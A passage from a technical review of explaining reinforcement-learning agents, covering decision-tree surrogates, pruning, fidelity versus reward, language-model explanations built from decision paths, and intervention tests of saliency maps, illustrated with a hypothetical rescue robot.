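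Scoring each action separately can reveal that the rules describe braking well and accelerating badly, which a single overall score would hide. But each score counts only the times the agent took that action, so a rule that recommended the rescue robot clear rubble in every situation would have a perfect activation rate for clearing. ILASP's examples help prevent such a rule because they also list the actions to exclude. Anyone who applies the score to rules from another source also needs to check for cases where the rules recommend an action the agent didn't take.

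### Keeping the rules few

Trees that imitate networks tend to grow far too large for a person to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that give an action. Even the tree for balancing a pole, which needs only a few leaves, grew far larger than that.

They compared three ways of cutting the trees back. The simplest limits the number of tests on any path. Another stops at nodes where nearly all the examples have the same action, as measured by an impurity score, 1 − Σp², where p is each action's share of the examples. Their own method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning, removes the least-visited nodes and reruns the tree after each cut. All three methods merge two neighbouring leaves that end up with the same action.

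A cut stands only if the new tree earns at least

R_min = min(max(R_prev − Δ, Φ), Γ)

Here R_prev is the reward before the cut, Δ is the largest loss allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest reward allowed. The ceiling Γ, which is the original tree's reward minus Δ, prevents one lucky run from setting the standard too high for later cuts. If a batch of cuts fails, the program halves the batch and tries again, so that only harmless nodes are removed.

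The table shows some of the trees this method produced for a simulated moon lander with continuous controls. The network they imitate scored about 263.

| Leaves | Reward (± spread) | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, but the rewards varied so much between runs that small differences mean little. On a pole-balancing task, the method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without performing worse. Some tasks were too hard even for the largest trees. A tree with 1,024 leaves for a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah earned a reward of 5,023, compared with the network's 8,898.

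Ringer and Tokic did not test their trees on people, and they acknowledge that the number of leaves may be a poor measure of how readable a tree is. A tree with 29 leaves is still about three times the size of the larger trees in the study by Narayanan and colleagues, where two in five participants failed the practice questions.

Pruning by reward is also a problem when the purpose is to explain an agent, because it checks whether the smaller tree performs well, not whether it still acts like the network. A rarely visited node may be one that an observer badly needs to know about. The rescue robot's battery test, for example, would be an early candidate for removal if the battery were seldom low. Ringer and Tokic's reward check should prevent its removal, but only if the trial runs are long enough for the battery to run down.

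Some methods build a small tree directly instead of imitating a network. In *SPOT*, Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues (2025) argue that imitation wastes a small tree's few tests on copying decisions that hardly affect the reward. Their method starts with a random policy and calculates the value of every situation under it. It then uses an exact search to find a tree that does best given those values, adjusting only a random part of the tree in each round. It repeats both steps and keeps the best tree it finds.

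The researchers limited the trees to three tests per path, and therefore to eight leaves. On nine tasks with 256 to 7,958 situations each, they compared SPOT with OMDT, an earlier method that treats the whole task as one large optimisation problem. They also tried starting SPOT from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. The table gives normalised returns after an hour for four of the tasks, and higher is better.

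| Task | Situations | OMDT | SPOT | SPOT, started from OMDT's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 625 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | −1.01 | −1.01 | −1.02 |
| FireWire communication | 4,093 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.64 |
| Wireless network (wlan1) | 6,825 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Eight rules are enough for some tasks with thousands of situations, but a good set is easy to miss. SPOT found a good tree for FireWire only with a head start, while in the tiger game the head start made the result worse. None of the methods did well at tic-tac-toe.

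SPOT requires a list of every possible situation and the probability of every result, which nobody has for a damaged building. It also creates a new policy, so its rules don't explain an existing agent.

Readers can misinterpret even eight short rules. In the tiger game, the tiger and the antelope move on a five-by-five grid. Xiong and colleagues describe the tiger as moving up when it is below the antelope, but the tree only tests whether the tiger is in the lower part of the grid. If the tiger is there but still above the antelope, it moves away from its prey. The actual rule is cruder than the sensible strategy they describe, though it often has the same effect.

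### Turning an explanation back into rules

Someone who reads "I clear rubble when a light is on" will expect the robot to clear rubble whenever a light is on. Terra and colleagues use this expectation to test explanations. They write an explanation, convert it into rules that a program can follow, and measure how closely the rules match the agent's behavior and how well the rules perform on their own.

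Their method of writing the explanation avoids truth tables. It works as follows for each action:

1. Divide each reading into levels, such as "low", "medium" and "high". The boundaries can come from an expert, from the median or from a small decision tree trained to predict the agent's action from that reading alone.
2. Sort the situations in which the agent took the action into clusters of similar ones.
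3. In each cluster, keep the most frequent descriptions until they cover a chosen share of the situations.
4. Keep only the readings that have the same level in all of these descriptions. Together they form one condition.
5. Put the conditions into a template, joined by "or".

The work grows in proportion to the number of predicates. To turn the text back into rules, a program gives each condition c a weight for each action a:

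w = N_ca / N_c

N_c is the number of recorded situations that meet the condition, and N_ca is the number of those in which the agent took the action. If a new situation meets conditions for several actions, the program adds up the weights for each action and chooses the action with the highest total. If it meets none, the program uses the nearest condition. Terra and colleagues tried four weightings, and with this one the program matched the agent's actions most often.

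They score the result in five ways:

- **Length** is the number of conditions.
- **Duplicates** are conditions that appear under more than one action, so a reader cannot tell which action to expect.
- **Coverage** is measured by the share of recorded situations that meet no condition, so lower is better.
- **Fidelity** includes accuracy, which is the share of actions matched, and recall, which is the share matched for each action, averaged over the actions. It also includes F1, which combines recall with a penalty for choosing an action when the agent did not.
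- **Return** is the reward the rules earn when they control the agent's task.

The team tested the method on three standard practice problems (balancing a pole on a cart, landing on the moon and driving an underpowered car up a hill) and on a simulated phone network. For each practice problem, they recorded about 10,000 steps of a trained agent. In the phone network, agents tilt the antennas of seven base stations up or down to serve 10,000 users.

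For the moon landing, the new method used 24.4 conditions on average, compared with 56.9 for Hayes and Shah's. But its shorter description left 17.2% of situations uncovered, while theirs covered them all. Neither method described the agent well, matching 41.4% and 42.8% of its actions respectively.

The number of levels made a larger difference. Averaged over all four tasks, going from two levels to five raised accuracy from 74.7% to 80.2% and F1 from 59.1% to 75.1%. It also reduced duplicates from 2.9 to 0.8 and increased length from 14.8 to 20.3 conditions. With seven levels, F1 fell slightly.

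Leaving out rare situations also raised F1, from 42.6% when the method kept everything to 54.4% when it kept the most common 70% of situations in each cluster. A single odd situation in a cluster can remove a reading from the condition and make the rule much too general. Terra and colleagues think most of these rare situations are outliers. That may be true of their data, but an apparent outlier could also be an unusual case that a person needs to know about. Handling each action separately gives some protection, because an action the agent seldom takes still gets its own clusters.

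They also tried two procedures for adjusting the boundaries between levels afterwards, one to reduce duplicates and the other to raise F1. For the car on the hill, the first cut duplicates from 1.9 to 0.9. The second made the text match the policy more closely, raising F1 from 87.0% to 88.9%, but it also made the text longer and more contradictory, with conditions rising from 15.7 to 18.7 and duplicates to 3.5.

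The results for the phone network show most clearly that matching the agent and performing well are different things.

| Policy | Conditions | Situations not covered | Actions matched | F1 | Average reward × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | | | | | 5.54 |
| Hayes and Shah's method | 17.0 | 0% | 72.0% | 60.2% | 5.27 |
| New method, 2 levels, duplicates reduced | 16.8 | 2.3% | 70.4% | 59.3% | 5.44 |
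| New method, 6 levels | 21.4 | 3.0% | 78.9% | 69.5% | 4.97 |
| New method, 6 levels, F1 raised | 20.0 | 2.9% | 80.2% | 70.7% | 5.05 |

The rules that matched the fewest of the network's actions earned the most reward. An operator who wants to replace the network would choose these rules, but someone who wants to understand it should prefer the rules with the highest F1 score. Terra and colleagues recommend the same.

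None of these texts would suit a naive observer. Each condition for the phone network can mention up to five readings, so an explanation with 20 conditions may contain close to 100 statements, but the length score counts only the conditions. The researchers didn't test the texts on people, and the texts' scores would be the same if every reading had an unintelligible name.

### High fidelity, poor play

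In symbols, the fidelity of a surrogate π̂ over a set of situations S is

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π̂(s) = π(s)]

The bracket is 1 if the surrogate and the agent choose the same action and 0 otherwise, so every disagreement counts equally.

Experiments with a framework called SILVER show that how often a simple model matches an agent's actions can be a misleading measure of how well it plays. SILVER calculates Shapley values for recorded situations, finds those on the border between one action and another, and fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to them. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended the framework to two Atari games by labeling each border point with the action the agent would choose. One surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man matched 82.9% of the agent's actions but played badly. Another, for Road Runner, matched only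 54.7% and scored higher than the agent.

These surrogates learned from very few examples, with one border point for each pair of actions: 36 for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) instead trained surrogates on every situation in 1,000 episodes, and several results improved. Decision trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the Ms. Pac-Man agents, and 98.9% and 102.7% of the return of two Road Runner agents.

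However, the mismatch between fidelity and return remained. For one moon-landing agent, a decision tree matched 78.0% of the agent's actions but achieved 45.6% of its return. A logistic regression, which calculates a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the most probable action, matched 73.0% of the actions and achieved 198.4% of the return.

A surrogate can disagree with the agent harmlessly if several actions are equally good. If the rescue robot is equally far from two unexplored rooms and the surrogate always picks the one the robot doesn't, its fidelity on those choices is zero, but it finds people just as fast. A surrogate can also match most of the agent's actions and still perform badly, if a few actions matter far more than the rest or if one mistake leads to others. A surrogate that matches 99% of actions will differ from the agent at least once in 87% of 200-step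 runs, assuming disagreements are independent. In Terra and colleagues' pole-balancing task, rules that matched over 70% of the agent's actions kept the pole up for only about a sixth of the best time.

Because of such results, Qian and colleagues treat return as their main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. This makes sense for choosing a surrogate to replace the agent, but a surrogate meant to explain the agent has to copy its mistakes too. A surrogate that earns twice the agent's return must be doing something different from the agent, and a person who learned the surrogate's rules would expect the agent to fly the lander better than it does.

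A perfect score can also be uninformative. One of the Ms. Pac-Man agents took the same action in all 173,506 recorded situations, so a tree with a single leaf matches it completely. Qian and colleagues rightly disregard that result.

It also matters whether people read the same tree that the researchers scored. ReShap displays trees cut to three levels but reports fidelity and return for the full versions. The displayed Ms. Pac-Man tree tests, for example, whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 represents. The paper also reports a study in which 50 people worked out which action a tree would give in four situations. The participants seem to have read the tree from Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, because the situations list features 2, 4 and 12 with values in the thousands, which fit that tree and not the new one. Whichever tree they read, following it correctly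 shows only that they could apply its tests, which doesn't establish that they understood the agent.

### The battery test

The rescue robot shows how a good fidelity score can hide a dangerous gap. Suppose its battery is low in 4% of the situations it visits, and a designer wants a tree with only three leaves:

- If no light is on, explore.
- If a light is on and there is rubble ahead, clear.
- If a light is on and there is no rubble, rescue.

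This tree chooses the same action as the robot in 96% of visited situations, but it is wrong whenever the battery is low because it never predicts recharging. Its recall is 100% for the other three actions and 0% for recharging, which averages to 75%.

VIPER's weights would help, but not enough. If light and rubble are each present half the time, the weights raise the low-battery situations from 4% to about 20% of the training examples. With only three leaves, the tree would still do best by ignoring the battery, because leaving out the light or the rubble would add even more error. Because the size limit causes the error, no choice of training examples can remove it.

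Adding a battery test at the top gives a tree with four leaves and a fidelity of 100%, which agrees with the robot in all 32 situations, including those it never visited. A designer can find this kind of gap by listing the situations where the surrogate and the agent disagree, instead of only counting them. If the disagreements all have something in common, such as a low battery, the designer can add a test for it.

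The list cannot show a wrong reason that never causes a disagreement, such as testing for a person instead of a light. Finding that mistake requires changing the light or the person while keeping the other the same.

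## Turning features and rules into sentences

The rescue robot's four rules are short enough to read aloud, but most agents need longer ones. A newcomer usually just wants a sentence about what they have seen, and programs can write one in several ways. Most of these sentences read well, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the reasons given came from the agent.

One way to compare the methods is to imagine two robots that make the same digging move in the same situation, one to reach lamps and the other to reach people. A method that produces the same sentence for both does not explain why either robot is digging.

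| Method | What the program works from | Would a different reason change the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The agent's rules, or a path through its decision tree | Yes, if the rules capture it |
| Rationalisation | The situation, the action and people's comments on their own play | No |
| Captioning | The screen alone, after training on sentences derived partly from saliency maps | Only after retraining |
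| Influence predictors | Models of each kind of reward, trained on the agent's experience | Sometimes |
| Language model with a decision path | The path, the action and general knowledge | Yes, if the path captures it |

### Templates

A template is a sentence with gaps that a program fills in, as in Hayes and Shah's method. The programmer writes the fixed words and the program fills the gaps from the rules, so it can't add a condition that the rules don't contain.

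The drawback is that a template repeats everything. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, give an example from a simulated search-and-rescue game in which an engineer that clears rubble and a medic that rescues victims move around a grid of 20 rooms. In the example, the engineer moves one room east, and the path through its decision tree has 32 conditions. Thirteen of these state only that the engineer is not in a particular room, and just two state that a room contains rubble.

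A programmer could shorten this list by replacing the thirteen negative statements with one naming the room the engineer is in, or by removing conditions until a minimal sufficient reason remains. But even then, a program would have to go beyond the rules to tell the reader which of the two heaps of rubble the engineer is heading for, or whether it is heading for rubble at all.

### Reasons borrowed from people

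In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2018) proposed explaining an agent's action as if a person had taken it. They acknowledge that the explanation need not reflect how the agent decided. They argue that people often lack full access to the causes of their own behaviour and make up a plausible reason when asked. Listeners still gain some insight from these accounts. However, a listener can usually count on sharing some of the other person's goals, whereas nothing in the rescue robot's network responds to people.

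The researchers used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog dodges cars and jumps between floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, which produced 225 comments matched to actions. From these, the researchers wrote a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a translation network to produce a sentence from a move and the situations before and after it.

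On situations held back from training, the network produced the right kind of sentence 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common kind would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. Because a sentence counted as right if it matched the grammar, these figures measure how well the network imitates human commentary, not whether the reasons it gave were the agent's.

In a second experiment, 53 people watched three robots that behaved identically and differed only in what they said. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the rationalisations. One participant felt they could get into the robot's mind, although its comments were not drawn from the agent's computation.

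A year later, *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the grammar with players' own words. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player explained it aloud, and the player could correct the transcript. Sixty players explained over 2,000 moves. The team trained one network on a seven-by-seven window around the frog and another on the whole board. For the same step to the right, the first network's explanation mentioned cars to the left and in front, while the second's was that a more central position would leave more time to react.

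The team asked 128 people to rate these sentences. Participants rated them higher than randomly chosen comments, which the researchers admit is a low standard, but lower than the best comments from human players. Some participants judged how understandable a comment was by whether they would have given the same reason themselves. They would therefore rate "I am digging to reach the person" as more understandable than the true reason for the rescue robot's behavior.

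Another 65 people compared the two networks directly.

| Question | Preferred the window | Preferred the whole board |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which is better after a mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which is better after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

However, the researchers had found that a reinforcement-learning agent could play Frogger well while seeing only a limited window of the board. An explanation based on the whole board could mention a car that such an agent had never observed. Most people preferred whole-board explanations, which were therefore less likely to be true of the agent. One participant wanted to know the agent's plans to catch mistakes early, but a rationalisation can describe a plan that does not exist.

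None of these experiments tested whether the sentences helped people predict what a trained agent would do. The moves in the 2019 videos came from human players, and *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) notes that the Frogger work mainly measured how well people felt they understood. In *Learning to Generate Natural Language Rationales for Game Playing Agents*, Ehsan and colleagues suggest using the method for video game characters. A believable comment may be all a player wants, but a person standing next to a real robot needs more than that.

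### Captions from the screen

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, objected that a program trained on people's commentary learns how people interpret an agent instead of how the agent works. To connect the training sentences more closely to the network, they started from object saliency maps like those Iyer and colleagues had made for Ms. Pac-Man. A group of people wrote strict rules for turning each map into a sentence about Ms. Pac-Man's move and the objects she was chasing or avoiding. The team then trained a captioning program on 19,419 screens with their sentences and kept 2,050 for testing.

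The program's encoder turns five successive frames of the game into a grid of visual features. Before each new word, an attention mechanism weights the parts of this grid, and a decoder uses the result to choose the word. In the best version, the weights depend on the words written so far.

Wang and colleagues draw these weights on the screen, so a ghost may light up as the program writes its sentence. The encoder belongs to the captioning program, not the agent, so the bright areas show only what the program used to choose its words, though a viewer could easily think they show what the agent was responding to. The agent affects the captions only through the saliency maps that the training sentences are based on.

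After training, the program receives only the screen, so it has to infer the agent's move and would write the same caption for a different agent that moved the other way. The best version named the right direction for 88% of the training screens but only 64% of the test screens. On the test screens, it mentioned dots almost every time they appeared in the correct sentence, but ghosts only 47% of the time, although ghosts are more likely to matter to someone who wonders why Ms. Pac-Man suddenly turned round.

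Results on new games could be even worse because the training and test screens came from the same 30 games. The researchers did not test the captions on people.

### Sentences about rewards and dangers

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, save information during training that the agent's Q-values don't keep separate. Designers first name the sources of reward, such as a goal or a dangerous staircase. For each source c, a program trains an extra model, called an influence predictor, on the agent's own experience:

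U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

This resembles the Q-learning rule, but each predictor uses only one source of reward and treats good and bad rewards alike. U_c therefore measures how strongly that source can affect the agent from situation s.

If an observer asks why the agent went down instead of up, the program simulates both routes, averages each predictor's output along each route and reports the sources that differ between them. A template then produces a sentence such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." Alabdulkarim and colleagues report that people given these explanations guessed the agent's actions better than people given other standard types of explanation.

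This method is more closely tied to the agent than a caption is, because the predictors are trained on the agent's own experience and its policy determines the simulated routes. But the predictors are still separate models, and their values are calculated as if the agent will next take whichever action leads most strongly to the source of reward being predicted. If the agent loses 10 points by falling down the stairs and the stairs are two steps away, the predictor gives the first step towards them a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if the agent always turns away in time. Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar problem with separate Q-values in the agent that kept walking into a wall below a treasure chest.

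The words "fear" and "feels" in the example sentence come from the person who wrote the template. The method does not measure fear or feelings, so it would be more accurate to write that the upper route passes near the stairs.

Like the earlier comparisons of expected rewards, this method wouldn't identify the lamp as the rescue robot's reason for digging.

### A language model with a decision path

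A language model can pick out the few conditions that matter from a list of 32 and suggest what the agent is trying to do. It can also make things up. Zhang and colleagues try to limit this by giving it a decision path to work from:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the agent, as in the previous section.
2. Find the path through the tree for the situation in question, and list its conditions.
3. Put the conditions and the action into a prompt. Add a description of the game, a note on what the conditions mean and three worked examples written by an expert.

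The prompt includes a warning that the agent may not act sensibly. The system explains an action only when the tree and the agent both choose it. For the engineer in one version of the search-and-rescue game, their choices differed about 17% of the time, so an observer would get no explanation in those situations, which may well be the ones where they need it most.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the agents' rules by hand so that they would know the reasons for the agents' actions when scoring the explanations. Searching agents explored every room before dealing with rubble or victims. Rescuing agents dealt with rubble and victims as they found them. A third kind followed a fixed route and ignored everything else.

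They compared the path with two alternatives. In one, the language model received samples of the agent's past situations and actions. In the other, it received only the current situation and action. An expert checked 20 explanations from GPT-4, released in 2023, for each method in each type of situation.

The difference was largest in ambiguous situations, where the agent's move fitted both searching and rescuing but its next move would reveal which it was doing.

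| Ambiguous situations | Path | Past actions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuing agent, strategy right | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Searching agent, strategy right | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Searching agent, type of goal right | 80% | 0% | 5% |
| Searching agent, exact goal right | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Searching agent, next move predicted | 90% | 5% | 30% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that any agent in a rescue game was rescuing. It did well when this was true and failed completely when it wasn't. It also failed for agents on a fixed route, whose strategy it identified correctly in 80% of cases when given the path, 5% when given past actions and 0% when given neither.

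One of the worked examples may have made this worse. Zhang and colleagues label it as a searching engineer's move, and three rooms in it are still unexplored. But the expert, who didn't know the agent's strategy, wrote that the engineer was probably heading for the nearest rubble. If the label is correct, the expert made the same mistake as GPT-4, and the prompts for both alternatives included that mistake. The path method's matching example also gives rubble as the reason, yet GPT-4 still identified most searching agents correctly when it had the path.

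The 35% in the table is a reason to be cautious about detailed explanations. GPT-4 could usually tell from the path that an agent was looking for unexplored rooms, but not which room it was going to, because the path doesn't show the destination. The explanation "it is searching" is therefore much more trustworthy than "it is searching for a way to room (3, 1)".

GPT-4 made the predictions in the last row from its own explanation. Including the path did not always help. When a rescuing agent was about to complete a goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted the move after that in 40% of cases with the path, 75% with past actions and 65% with neither. The path contains only the tests for the current move, which give little information about what comes next. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the full current situation to the prompt.

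Good predictions can also come with a wrong explanation. Given the past actions of agents on a fixed route, GPT-4 predicted 65% of their next moves but almost never identified their strategy. It detected that the agents moved north and south, but not the reason they did so.

The path also reduced the number of invented facts. Giving GPT-4 past actions sometimes led to more invented facts than giving it no extra information, apparently because it answered more cautiously with less information.

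In a larger automated comparison across three games, another language model usually ranked the path explanations first, although not on every criterion in Pac-Man. Changing the prompt format made little difference.

These results show that a language model can describe a good path fairly accurately, but not that the path reflects how a deep network chose its action. The scored agents followed simple rules, which a decision tree can represent well. A tree that imitates a network may produce the same actions through a different process. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, and argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful.

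### Whether a misleading sentence is worse than none

Zhang and colleagues also tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent in the search-and-rescue game and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything they thought was false, and predicted again. The explanation came from GPT-4 given the path, GPT-4 given past actions, a template that listed the path, or a human expert.

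People predicted significantly better with the path explanations than with past-action explanations, templates or no explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the path explanations and the expert's (p = 0.455), but that test relied on just 16 cases in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other to a wrong one. The p-value corresponds to a 10-to-6 split of those cases, and 16 cases are too few to show that the two kinds are equally good.

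The study did not directly test whether a misleading explanation is worse than none, but its published odds ratios give some indirect evidence. An odds ratio compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in two groups. If people with no explanation were right half the time, a ratio of 4.0 would mean that people with the path explanation were right 80% of the time, and a ratio of 14.2 would mean 93%. However, the paper's main text and appendix match the same three ratios to different comparisons.

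| Path explanation compared with | Odds ratio in the main text | Odds ratio in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Past-action explanation | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Template | 18.1 | 4.0 |

In both the main text and the appendix, the path has a larger advantage over past-action explanations than over no explanation. Past-action explanations therefore seem to have done worse than none, by a factor of about 3.5 in the main text and 1.3 in the appendix. The smaller difference could easily be due to chance. It is unclear whether templates helped, because they seem to have done worse than no explanation in the main text but better in the appendix.

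Participants were also poor at spotting invented facts. The statements they marked as false were not significantly associated with the ones that were actually false, even though the instructions had warned them, with an example, that explanations could be wrong. The study had too few participants to rule out a weak ability to detect errors, but it would have detected a reliable one.

Participants' preferences would not have protected them either. They strongly preferred the path explanations to templates. They also preferred the expert's explanations to the path explanations, which were the only ones the study compared with the expert's. They had no significant preference between path and past-action explanations, despite the large difference in how well they predicted. In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that a past-action explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but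 accepted it because it could have been true of some other agent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent invented facts instead of relying on readers to find them.

### Summaries of a whole policy

Language models can also describe an agent's general habits. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) records 50 episodes of an agent's behaviour and uses fixed rules to describe each observation and action in words. GPT-4 Turbo then summarises the record. To avoid an unusual result, *SySLLM* generates ten summaries and measures how close each is to their average meaning. It keeps the fifth closest, because the closest summaries tend to be too general and the furthest too specific.

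The tests covered six trained agents and one that acted at random, in small grid games with tasks such as finding a key and unlocking a door. The summary of the random agent described its behaviour as unstructured, which is encouraging because a language model could easily have invented a purpose for it.

Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched videos of the trained agents, each about two minutes long, and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with partial matches counting as half. By the same scoring, the students accepted 82% of the points in the generated summaries. All three students who assessed one agent rejected the statement that it frequently checks for walls around it. That statement is about how the agent uses its observations, which neither the language model nor the students could see. The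 students' agreement with the other points is evidence that the summaries describe the agents' behaviour well, but not that they explain why the networks produce it.

In a study with 192 people, 75.5% thought the text was better than a video of selected moments for understanding an agent. But when participants matched a summary to one of three agents, the text did not help them significantly more than the video on any of the three questions. On one question, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate. One participant believed the text had revealed the agent's "strategies and code", although GPT-4 Turbo had received only a record of the agent's observations, actions and rewards.

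The rescue robot's training runs would be harder to summarize correctly, because they don't show whether the robot responds to lamps or to people. A language model would very probably say people, just as GPT-4 mistook searching agents for rescuers.

### One sentence, checked word by word

Suppose the rescue robot's decision path is "battery fine, light on, rubble ahead", ending in "clear", and a language model explains the decision with the sentence "I am clearing the rubble because someone is trapped behind it." The table compares the path with the explanation.

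| Part of the sentence | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I am clearing the rubble" | From the path | The path tests for rubble and ends in this action |
| Clearing is a step towards a rescue | Inferred | With the rubble gone and the light still on, the robot's next action would be to rescue |
| "someone" as the reason | Invented | The path has no test for a person |
| "trapped" | Invented | No reading measures whether a person can move |
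| "behind it" | Invented | The readings don't show where a person is in relation to the rubble |

A person is visible in this situation, so anyone who compared the sentence with the scene would find "someone" correct. The mistake is presenting that person as the reason. To catch it, a designer has to compare the sentence with the path as well as the scene.

The sentence also leaves out the light and the battery. An observer who took it as a rule would expect the robot to dig whenever there is a person and some rubble. That is the case in 8 of the 32 situations, but the robot digs in only 2 of those 8. The observer would also be surprised by the 2 situations where it digs with nobody there.

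A better version is "I am clearing the rubble ahead because a light is on and my battery is fine. I will probably attempt a rescue next." The first sentence contains only what is on the path, and the second is clearly a prediction. A designer can tell the language model to keep the two separate, and a program can then check each condition in the first sentence against the path. A newcomer may find the mention of a light odd, but it gives them a reason to ask why a rescue robot responds to lamps.

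This check depends on the path being correct. If the tree had wrongly learned to test for a person, the program would have approved "someone" as the reason.

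## Checking the reasons against the network's own computation

Suppose the tree behind the rescue robot's explanations had learned to test for a person instead of a light:

- If the battery is low, recharge.
- Otherwise, if no person is visible, explore.
- If a person is visible and there is rubble ahead, clear.
- If a person is visible and there is no rubble, rescue.

Like the altered list of tests described earlier, this four-leaf tree picks the same action as the robot in every situation the robot visited, but in only 24 of the 32 situations overall. Every sentence based on the tree would give the person as the reason.

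Longer records of the same behaviour would not help. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports that a complete record of one pole-balancing agent contains about 97,646 steps, but a reader cannot learn from it how the agent would act in situations it never visited.

To catch a false reason, researchers have to intervene, which means changing one thing while holding the rest fixed and seeing what happens. They have done this to agents' inputs, weights and internal values. They have also built networks whose reasons they already knew, to test whether explanation methods can recover them.

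| Test | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs | The action doesn't depend on the named feature as claimed | How the network gets from the input to the action |
| Randomise the weights | The explanation doesn't come from what the network learned | Whether the explanation is correct |
| Plant a known rule | The method misses reasons that are really there | Whether the method works on networks whose rules nobody knows |
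| Alter internal values | The network doesn't use that information as claimed | What else the action depends on |

The tests generally become stronger and more laborious from top to bottom, although randomising the weights can only rule methods out.

### Changing the inputs

The simplest test is to change the situation and compare the explanation's prediction with what the agent does. The table starts from the robot's decision to clear the rubble and changes one reading at a time.

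| Change | Tree's prediction | Robot's action | Possible in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery low | Recharge | Recharge | Yes |
| No rubble ahead | Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| No unexplored room nearby | Clear | Clear | Yes |
| Light off, person still visible | Clear | Explore | No |
| No person, light still on | Explore | Clear | No |

Either of the last two changes shows that the reason is false. If the light goes off while the person stays visible, the tree predicts that the robot will keep digging, but the robot leaves to explore. The tree passes the other three tests because those situations could occur in training.

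In a real building, it is hard to change only one thing. Switching off the lamp in a dark room may also hide the person from the robot's camera. If the robot then stopped digging, the tester couldn't tell whether it had responded to the lamp going off or to losing sight of the person. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention because it changes more than the tester intended. The tester could repeat the experiment in daylight or set the light reading directly.

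Atrey and colleagues examined how well researchers supported 46 claims drawn from saliency maps in 11 papers. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas of the map to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour, but they gave further experimental evidence for only 3. Some claims were impossible to test. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show that a network had misunderstood something.

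They then tested three claims of their own, using editable versions of Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Saliency maps are often bright around a tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. The team moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed about as bright in its new position. Instead, it became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The team measured brightness, not where the ball went, so the result casts more doubt on the map as evidence of aiming than on whether the agent aims for tunnels.

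The second claim concerned Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, in which the map often showed the score as brightly as the player's figure. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route, since the game always runs the same way. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. Every change affected the agent's rewards, typically because it died early, and some did more damage than others. Yet the score's brightness followed nearly the same course throughout, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The agent did depend on the score, but the map couldn't show how the score affected its play.

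Enemies in Amidar also seemed brighter when they were close to the player, as if the agent had learned to watch for nearby danger. In 1,000 recorded frames, the relationship was weak at best. One of the five enemies showed a statistically clear correlation in the expected direction (−0.28), but when the team moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations for all five shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04.

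What a tester puts in place of a hidden object can also change the result. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, started with a completely covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, in the order of their brightness on the saliency map. If the map is right about which pixels matter, the agent's preference for its original action should return quickly. They measured this preference by the action's advantage, which Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines as its Q-value minus the average Q-value of all the available actions:

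A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1/n) Σ Q(s, b)

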